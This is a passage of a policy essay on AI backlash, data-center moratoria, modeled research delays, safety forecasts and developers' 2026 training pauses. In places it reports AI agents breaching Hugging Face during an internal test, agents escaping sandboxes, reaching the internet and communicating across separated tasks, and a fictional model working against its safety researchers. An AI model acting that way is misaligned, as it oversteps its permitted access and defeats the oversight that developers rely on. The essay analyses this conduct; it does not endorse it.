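Starting pretraining six weeks later postpones one model but barely changes what Anthropic knows how to build months later, because its staff and existing models could keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the delay. When pretraining starts, it can use those improvements, so the new model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

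Measures that limit research itself do more, according to estimates from the same group.

| Measure | Modeled delay |
| --- | --- |
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days instead | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
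| Use at most 15% of compute to make models more capable, from January 2027 | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems carry out AI research and improve very rapidly. A waiting period affects this more than a single postponement does because it applies to every new model, and each model would have helped build the next. But in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) point out that research continues with the last model a company deployed, which is only slightly worse. Using the AI Futures Project's model, they found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

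The 15% cap would cut the share of compute for capabilities research from 64% to 15%, a 77% reduction in that compute. If compute grows threefold a year, the delay formula gives a delay of about 1.3 years, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year. This agreement is some evidence that the formula is useful for large losses too, though both calculations depend on uncertain assumptions about how research uses compute.

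For the same amount of lost computing, a blocked data center should cause more delay than Anthropic's postponement, because it leaves less compute for experiments as well as for training. But if opposition only makes a company wait six weeks for a building it wanted for one large training run, the effect may again be a delay of only days.

### Whether progress would catch up later

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose limits on compute because of "compute overhang", the potential for a fast jump in capability that builds up when training is restricted while chips or methods keep improving. If the limit suddenly ended, companies could train much larger models almost at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that such a jump requires that companies escape the limit or see it end suddenly, and that they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

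If compute normally triples each year but stays level for one year, companies that then resumed the old rate of growth would remain a year behind. To catch up within the next year, they would have to increase their compute ninefold.

A company that has chips but is barred from using them for large training runs could catch up quickly once the restriction ends. After a ban on new data centers ends, developers would still have to build them, with lead times of one to three years, so most of the lost compute would return gradually. A pause like the one in Texas could produce a faster rebound if developers kept their sites and equipment ready, because many projects might then connect to the grid at about the same time.

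AI methods could improve during a pause even if companies built no data centers. Researchers short of computing power might work harder on efficiency, and better algorithms could let later data centers do more. But AI Impacts points out that companies learn from each larger training run, and that better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next one. A company that misses a run loses some of that knowledge and money, so it probably couldn't catch up completely.

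Of the limits considered here, a cap on research like Larsen and Dean's would probably leave the largest overhang. The chips would be serving customers in finished data centers, so companies could move them back to research as soon as the cap ended. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end of a limit from the start, for example by raising the limit gradually.

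## Forecasts and safety plans in which the public mood changes

Karnofsky's nearcast keeps the public mood fixed, but several forecasts and plans for advanced AI written since 2022 include an angry public. They differ on what makes people angry, when it happens and how much effect their anger has.

### An early poll on backlash

In 2022, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked his Twitter followers how likely a strong, organized backlash against AI was in the next 20 years. The poll drew 1,203 votes. Of the 1,106 people who gave a likelihood, about 69% put it above 20%, which was much higher than Miller had expected.

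Only about 1% of his followers voted, and most of his followers were male and college-educated, so the poll is poor evidence of what anyone else thought. The threshold was also low. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over 20 years is only about 1.1% a year:

1 − 0.8^(1/20) = 0.011

Miller also asked whether anyone had estimated when a backlash might come and how far it could delay or stop AI. He thought the argument that companies and governments had irresistible reasons to build AI quickly overlooked stigma. Other movements had made some practices disreputable despite strong government and corporate support, and a movement against AI might do the same to AI research. Others in the discussion expected job losses to cause the backlash and worried that it would become partisan. One thought people concerned about AI safety should prepare to use the backlash.

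### The angry public in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain until AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027. That July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, but it keeps racing because it fears losing to China.

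OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to *The New York Times*. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee, through which government officials and company leaders jointly manage OpenBrain.

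In *AI 2027*, public anger is only one reason for the committee. Officials were already nervous before the leak because AI kept improving faster than they expected and OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. The same outrage precedes both of the scenario's endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on, so the backlash helps get the government involved but doesn't determine what it decides. The backlash also comes only about two months before superintelligence, which is too late for an election and probably for a law.

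### How 2026 compared with the scenario

*AI 2027* describes people fearing for their jobs in late 2026 and an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Real protests were much smaller. The largest of the early 2026 protests covered in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* drew up to 500 people by the organizers' count. PauseAI's London march in November drew nearly 1,000.

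The scenario's dates may have been too early. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real events were moving roughly 65% as fast as events in the scenario. At that pace, a protest due 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months (20 / 0.65), in late 2027, and the leak would happen in early 2029. But public anger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as technical progress.

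Public opposition to AI spread through local government and elections faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario's 2026 has no wave of local bans on data centers and no candidates who win office by opposing them. It includes public dislike of AI, but in the form of street protests over jobs, while most of the actual action in 2026 was about data centers.

They were closer on salience. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* stood by a prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, before the fictional leak. One critic thought this underestimated the reaction to AI that could hack on its own. The project replied that the poll is hard to move, since climate change had received only 1% the month before. In 2026, AI agents did hack companies, and tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign, but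 only 1% of American voters named AI as what drove their vote. Both sides therefore had a point, because hacking by AI can quickly mobilize a minority without making AI a top issue for everyone else.

Another critic, Max Harms, expected AI companies to be more popular than they are in the scenario. The writers answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would fall as people lost jobs. By September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which fits the writers' view better, though no later figure for the same poll question settles the disagreement.

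### Why the scenario leaves out greater unrest

A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of compute and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen, but that its own scenario included only developments it thought more likely than not.

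To illustrate the difference, the group supposed that a crash, a war and public unrest each had a 30% chance. None would belong in a story made of likely events. If they were independent, though, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

or about two in three. A reader who treats the most likely story as the full forecast will therefore expect too smooth a path. The real chance is probably somewhat lower than two in three, because a war could cause a crash and a crash could cause unrest, so the three would tend to come together.

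The AI Futures Project's disagreement with the commentator Anton Leicht is harder to resolve. Leicht argued that progress would slow as AI became more important, partly because society would push back. The project agreed that this effect was real, but expected the intelligence explosion to take only about a year and to happen mostly out of public view. It argued that companies could keep investors interested with private demonstrations. Leicht replied that investment on the scale AI needs depends on successful public products.

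So far, Leicht seems right about the years before an intelligence explosion. Companies have sold AI to huge numbers of people while building data centers that nobody can hide, and the public has formed opinions about both. But if the explosion began in data centers that were already running, the public might not learn of it in time to affect it.

### Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will

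Public anger matters most to safety if it changes what governments and companies will give up to reduce risk. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, built a set of plans around this variable in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time it gives for safety | Work it favors |
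| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large safety investment and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety work while the government protects a lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Using the company's lead to make AI safe enough to take over much of the work |
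| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Cheap measures that need little computing power |

A fifth plan, E, is for situations with even less will than Plan D assumes. The handover in Plan C could be "janky", in Greenblatt's word, because a company with a few months to spare can't check everything. Karnofsky's Magma, with 6 to 24 months to spare, falls between Plans B and C.

The large gap between A and the rest means that a small change in the chance of international cooperation matters a lot. Suppose public pressure raised the chance of Plan A by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of Plan C by as much. If Plan C gives six months, the expected time for safety work would rise by

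0.10 × (120 − 6) = 11.4 months

By comparison, a year of data center cancellations at the early-2026 pace would delay frontier AI by about two months, and no one would have to use that time for safety work. A backlash could therefore matter more through its effect on governments than through the data centers it stops. But it could also make a deal less likely, and a drop of even 2 percentage points would roughly offset the gain from the cancellations.

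Greenblatt's framework allows will to change, which partly answers the criticism that safety planners ignore politics. But it ranks will on a single scale, and the backlash of 2026 fits that scale badly. A state that freezes data center construction over water and power bills has made a large sacrifice, but it may have no interest in funding research on misalignment.

### Public mood in other plans

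The AI Futures Project gives public anger a larger role in another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. An AI product causes deaths in an intensive care unit after months of anger over unemployment and suicides linked to AI. Protests break out in several states and the company withdraws the product. Congress then passes a bill that gives the Department of Energy access to advanced models for security tests, along with $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

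In that story, public anger about jobs leads to a law on model safety, partly because Congress had already debated the bill for a long time. In 2026, many legislators had bills on data centers ready, so public anger was more likely to produce rules on data center construction than on model safety.

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) sets out the group's own version of Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and under verification. AI becomes the central political issue as the 2028 election approaches, with people worried about the economy and a possible intelligence explosion, and the international agreement follows in 2029. The plan therefore depends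 partly on the public mood.

The plan doesn't fully match what opponents of data centers want, because it restrains algorithms more than chips and would let companies keep adding compute. One commenter preferred heavy limits on compute and thought these alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That approach would be much easier to combine with a movement against data centers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander urges readers to ask whether a politician who proposes a data center ban has a vision of where it all ends.

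Other readers of *AI 2040* thought political will might appear suddenly. One called this one of the most likely ways for humanity to get lucky and wanted a plan ready for it. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests, with low confidence, that alarming events are roughly on track to scare governments into such a deal.

Developers' technical plans put much less weight on the public. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but concentrates on technical answers to the first two. Under a 2025 plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers audit a model, retrain it if they find problems, and repeat. If they keep failing, they are to change plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. The plan's steps are about models, but at that point it depends on whether governments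 and rivals are willing to listen.

By summer 2026, many people at the AI companies were asking for outside restraint. Fortune (2026) reports widespread alarm after AI activity from OpenAI's internal testing breached Hugging Face, another AI company. It also describes a letter calling for internationally coordinated tools to slow development. OpenAI researchers also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. One of them, Alex Zhao, warned in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who no longer think their companies can safely slow the race on their own. They need outside political will, even if their companies' technical plans don't include a way to get it.

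Tens of thousands of people went further in late 2025 by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Under these terms, public opinion could keep the ban in place even after researchers had solved the technical problems.

| Plan or scenario | Role of the public mood |
| --- | --- |
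| Karnofsky's nearcast | Held fixed |
| *AI 2027* | Hostile throughout, then helps bring in government oversight after a leak |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Causes a product withdrawal and a safety law after deaths |
| Greenblatt | Enters through political will, which varies between plans |
| *AI 2040* | Grows more anxious before an international deal |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Outside the technical measures |
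| Superintelligence statement | Must consent before development resumes |

### Forecasts and their record so far

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. AI was not yet on Gallup's list of voters' most important issues, but McGuire expects that to change as AI disrupts the economy and national security.

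Forecasters on a play-money prediction market were less sure. On *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* and related questions, they gave a 50% chance that AI would be one of voters' top three issues in 2028. Forecasts on the same market were 42% at another time, and 59% for the top five. AI is less likely to rank first than to rank in the top three, so these forecasters would have disagreed with McGuire.

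The market also gave a 14% chance that Americans would say AI does more good than harm in Gallup's 2026 survey. They didn't, so the forecast was right, but it was an easy one because only 12% had said more good in 2025, while 31% had said more harm. Even 14% looks too high for a reversal within a year.

Another set of prices suggests that few people were trading carefully, so prices like these are weak evidence about 2028. Traders put the chance that at least 2% of Americans would name technology as the most important problem by the end of 2025 at 12%, and the chance that at least 5% would at 11%. These prices imply a 92% chance (11/12) that the share would reach 5% if it reached 2%, which is hard to believe for an issue that rarely reached 1%.

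Expert panels have also started to consider government action. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The US government order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 at least comes close to such a restriction.

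That order also counts against a forecast in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which argued in November 2025 that policy would probably stay favorable to the industry unless the public mobilized on a large scale. Culpepper makes a similar argument about quiet politics. But officials can also choose to restrain companies when they face little public pressure, and concern about national security seems to have been enough to make them do so in June.

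The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt have better forecasting records than most. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the predictions in *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far, and notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. But skill at forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to politics, and *AI 2027* did not predict the fight over data centers.

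### Whether people sleepwalk into disaster

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters tend to underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. Marx, for example, predicted revolution but didn't expect governments to prevent it with reforms. One cause of this "sleepwalk bias" is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts.

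A simple formula separates the parts of the argument:

risk = p × (1 − r × k)

The risk of disaster is *p*(1 − *rk*), where *p* is the chance of disaster if nobody reacts, *r* is the chance that people react in time, and *k* is the share of the danger that their reaction removes. If *p* is 40%, *r* is 80% and *k* is 50%, the risk is 24%, but a forecaster who ignores reactions will estimate it at 40%.

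Some events in 2026 support Schubert. AI company staff called for a slowdown within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the White House, which had opposed regulation, began to control releases. A prediction may also prompt people to prevent what it describes. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. If the scenario led any of them to act, its worst ending became less likely, and its critics might then count the scenario as a failed forecast.

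But people can also react too late. A reader of Schubert's post offered the First World War as an example of "anti-sleepwalk bias". The crisis of 1914 lasted more than a month, long enough for people to expect diplomats to find a way out, but the diplomats failed. The reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, was much more effective, and by 1959 the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. A response that took two years would come too late in *AI 2027*, where the public has two months.

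The public can also react in time but to something other than the danger. In the example above, if *k* is 5% instead of 50%, the risk is 38%, almost as high as if nobody had reacted. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* predicted that mass protest would most likely start over job losses or government surveillance, not the risk of extinction. The 2026 votes on data centers are an even clearer example, since people reacted early and in large numbers, but mostly to power bills, water and noise. Schubert's argument is about dangers people can see, and a misaligned model may show no visible signs of danger until something goes wrong.

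### Which part of the charge holds

In the best-known scenarios, AI is unpopular and the public plays a part in events. Greenblatt has different plans for different levels of political will. The charge that safety planning ignores the public is therefore wrong about both. It does apply to the developers' technical plans, which mostly leave the public out, but a plan for auditing a model doesn't need to account for public opinion.

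The criticism applies more to planners' assumptions about what the public will react to. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the decisive anger follows a leak or a death caused by AI, so people demand action on the models themselves. Yitzi's alternative, in which protest helps slow the growth of compute, is closer to what happened in 2026. Planners who count on a frightening event to create political support for action also need to plan for a public that has already spent years fighting data centers, and for politicians who have already promised to respond to that opposition.

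## Whether a backlash opens or closes options for safety

People who want AI developed safely disagree about whether to use public anger. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* describes three ways it could slow unsafe development. First, whistleblowers are more likely to take the risk of speaking up if they expect public support. Second, anger leads companies to claim they care about safety, even insincerely, and activists and investors can later hold them to what they said. Third, even failed local bans and investigations by attorneys general create friction by showing companies that a visible mistake could hurt them badly. The essay argues that using public anger is fairly safe because public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them.

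In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks safety organizations shouldn't try to recruit and organize citizens, but has no objection to citizens getting involved. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, while useful safety policy changes with the technology. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been unworkable by 2025. Members of a safety movement also can't measure whether they are reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners could count deaths and move on from seat belts to car design. Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward causes that are easier to explain.

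Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different motives behind one policy. But some of the same leaders later rallied many of the same voters over immigration, so movements can change their demands, though not necessarily in a useful direction.

### A negotiated slowdown

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was responding to the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and to AI's much faster improvement since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but limits on speed would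 need an agreement among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, with authoritarian governments.

Public support could help because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym gave rough numbers for this problem. Suppose a careful company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes the outcome worse. But suppose also that the chance would be 90% if everyone slowed down, and that rivals would follow the company's example with probability *q*. Stopping is the better choice if

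0.90*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which is true when *q* is more than two-thirds. If public pressure raised *q* from 50% to 70%, the company should stop instead of racing.

American voters can raise *q* for American companies but have little influence over Chinese ones. The Chinese public is unlikely to apply similar pressure. In a 2024 Ipsos poll cited in the discussion of *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, 80% of Chinese respondents were excited about products that use AI, compared with 34% of Americans.

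One critic of Senator Sanders's proposed data center moratorium argues that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months and would leave China free to continue. The critic also says the campaign for it would use up political support that a treaty needs. The critic would prefer an international ban on superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring compute to verify compliance. But the critic thinks the bill could still do good if it fails but makes a pause easier to discuss, or if it passes and pushes the hardest decisions into the next administration.

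Whether domestic pressure helps American negotiators depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect. If they think American voters will force a slowdown anyway, they have no reason to offer anything in return. If they doubt that any American government could restrain its companies, public support for limits makes an American promise more believable. A ban on data centers commits the United States to restraint without requiring anything in return. A law that limited training only once other major powers did the same would let negotiators offer American restraint in exchange for theirs.

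So far, public concern has not produced a negotiated slowdown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House was considering making the accord binding, but it would still mostly cover how companies supervise their work, not how fast they go.

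In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself slow development, but it could make a slowdown easier to negotiate. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, so he wants less than many of the protesters do.

### Rules on dangerous models

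A backlash could bring new votes for oversight. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that public alarm about technologies such as cars, television and the internet has usually led to new rules. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organized groups will shape what it does. If McCoy is right, AI will be a political issue even if safety advocates stay away, and others will draft the legislation.

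Leicht agrees that public support matters, and credits it with helping to defeat the proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. But Leicht thinks this support persuaded senators because it looked genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing it, the industry could have dismissed the callers as part of a funded campaign. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and activism is a less reliable sign of that when someone has paid for it.

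This is a real risk, but opponents make the accusation even with little evidence. The investor Kevin O'Leary blamed Chinese money for opposition to data centers, but voters still passed nearly all the proposed limits in November. Election results are harder to dismiss than phone calls, because a campaign can pay for advertising but can't pay people for their votes.

A greater danger is that public anger leads to laws that do little for safety. A legislator could try to satisfy voters asking for "AI regulation" with many measures that would do nothing about a model that deceives its developers. McGuire argues that the longer politicians put off serious policy, the more likely they are to pass something hasty after a crisis, which could damage American competitiveness without protecting people. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* asks whether intermittent pressure can last long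 enough to produce broad safeguards. It reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while only 15% think there is enough regulation now.

Critics also worry that the fight over data centers could turn safety into a partisan cause. The critic of the Sanders bill expects people to see a construction ban as an environmental measure from the left, whatever Sanders says about extinction. Opponents could then describe any later limit on compute the same way, and Republicans who might have supported testing of dangerous models would have a reason to refuse.

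By November 2026, partisan disagreement over data centers had not clearly extended to AI safety. In *Newsweek*'s scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress were far apart on data centers but close on AI safety. Safety organizations could change this by campaigning for bans on data center construction, which would give legislators a reason to treat the two issues as one.

The backlash wasn't necessary for the first safety laws. California and New York enacted rules for developers of advanced AI in 2025, before most of the measured rise in opposition to data centers. At the federal level, Amodei was still outlining possible legislation in late November 2026. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development more generally.

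Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum that most state rules could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, adding that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. Few people are likely to rally over these details, but an angry Congress could easily get them wrong. For example, it might pass a popular rule on electricity bills as part of a deal that also overrides state safety laws.

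In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. A legislature that slow may have only one chance to act before AI changes again. In that case, safety advocates would gain most from a burst of public anger if they already had a bill drafted and sponsors in both parties.

### Why developers paused in 2026

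Some safety measures don't need a law, because developers can slow down by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early August | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model | It could not rule out "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's possible cyber ability |
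| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment before training |

Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* reported the first slowdown, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the second. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Both August measures affected reinforcement learning or other work on existing models, while Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the September pause.

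Neither company gave public pressure as a reason. Amodei said Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

A company may prefer not to mention pressure, because restraint looks more responsible if it seems voluntary. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed pausing jointly with rivals. This followed viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and news of agents working together to escape their test environments. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* mentioned a threat of Senate action by Sanders in the same headline as the August pause. That shows OpenAI was under political pressure at the time, but not that the pressure caused the pause.

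The timing suggests that incidents and test results mattered more than public opinion. OpenAI acted within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, while Annenberg's surveys had found no rise in negative views of AI between late winter and summer. But another accident would harm a company more if the public were already hostile, so the two causes overlap.

Pressure from employees and recruits may also matter more than general opinion. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so. A company that needs a few hundred rare specialists has good reason to care what they think, even if it can ignore most of the public. European supermarkets had similar influence over genetically modified food.

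### Caution or public relations

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* concedes that companies might respond to hostility with "safetywashing", advertising their caution without becoming more careful. It still defends lip service, using the oil industry as an example. BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign did not end its oil business, but the essay argues that the realistic alternative was no change at all. In 2018, after years of pressure from investors, ExxonMobil published climate risk reports that those investors could then use.

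But companies can drop promises they made under pressure once the pressure eases. In 2025 BP cut its planned spending on renewable energy and put more money into oil and gas. Altman's position on regulation has also changed. Brookings notes that he asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023 but told it in May 2025 that none was needed. Sixteen months later, after the Hugging Face intrusion, he was discussing a joint pause.

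One way to judge a promise is by what the company gives up for it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment, which would be a lot to give up just for show. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public commitment if it were fake.

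How much OpenAI lost by pausing is harder to judge. In September the company was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It may therefore have had other uses for the chips a pause freed. But it also delayed work on some of its most valuable models while rivals continued.

A simple calculation shows why hostility can encourage either caution or concealment. Suppose that an accident happens with probability *p*, the public finds out about it with probability *v*, and the company then loses *L* in fines, sales and legal costs. Its expected loss is

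*p* × *v* × *L*

A company can reduce this loss by preventing accidents or by hiding them. Suppose *p* is 10%, *v* is 80% and *L* is $10 billion, so the expected loss is $800 million. Halving either the risk of an accident or the chance of discovery would save the company $400 million. If public anger doubles *L*, either would save $800 million, and the company has twice as much reason to do whichever is cheaper.

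Public anger is more likely to make companies careful if they can't easily hide accidents. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would make accidents harder to hide, as would protection for whistleblowers and rules on reporting incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants governments to require them at other companies.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

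On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

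Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12. Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, but allows each to reach the same decision separately. The plaintiffs will therefore have to show that the companies made an agreement, and favorable replies to an essay may not be enough. If the companies did make one, a concern for safety might not justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to unsafe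 work.

The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A company's legally safest options are therefore to slow down alone and lose its lead, or to slow down with the government's help. Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government should mediate safety talks between companies or at least make them possible.

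The suit shows how distrust of AI companies can obstruct cooperation on safety. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Many safety advocates are just as worried about extinction but want the companies to reach such an agreement. Public pressure could persuade the government to authorize one openly, though voters might see an exemption as a favor to the industry.

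### Who ends up in the lead

Restraint could do harm if it falls mainly on careful companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and, at each one, show that their safeguards are good enough before continuing. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

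How much of its lead a company loses by slowing down depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic's six-week delay would have used up almost half of a three-month lead if everyone else had kept working at full speed. But OpenAI's two pauses with known dates lasted about 14 and 11 days, or 25 in total. If each day of pausing set a company back by a day, Anthropic would have lost about 17 days relative to OpenAI. The real loss was probably smaller, because the delay barely slowed Anthropic's research.

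Some critics have the opposite worry, that a slowdown would protect the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. If companies wrote the rules, they might choose standards they already met but newer competitors could not afford to meet.

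Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how useful it is for a safety-minded company to lead. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others into a "race to the top" on safety, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic makes its rivals race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If Anthropic lost its lead because of a backlash, safety would suffer less if Mowshowitz is right than if Amodei is.

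The effect also depends on what form the backlash takes. A hostile public can punish companies for honesty, because publishing their accidents gives angry customers and lawyers more to use against them. Local bans do more harm to companies that can't afford spare sites, however careful they are. Government control over releases affects whichever company has the most advanced model, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

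There is no good evidence yet that the backlash has changed which company leads. The largest delays so far came from companies' own decisions, and all the leading developers kept access to large amounts of compute. A rule that applied to every developer would be the safest use of public pressure in this respect, because it would not penalize the first company to become more careful.

### Whether hostility drives models out of sight

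A company facing angry customers might stop releasing its best models and use them only internally. Leicht warns that a safety movement could mistake this for victory. The public would see fewer dangerous products, but the company could still use the models to write code and design their successors. Outsiders would have fewer chances to test the models.

The accidents of 2026 support this concern, because some of the most alarming ones involved models that companies were testing internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the September pause followed a failure in a research environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then tested its defenses with its strongest models, which found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed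 to be separate. A law that applied only to public releases might not cover any of this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, whether or not they plan to sell the model. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, so outsiders would need to check them carefully.

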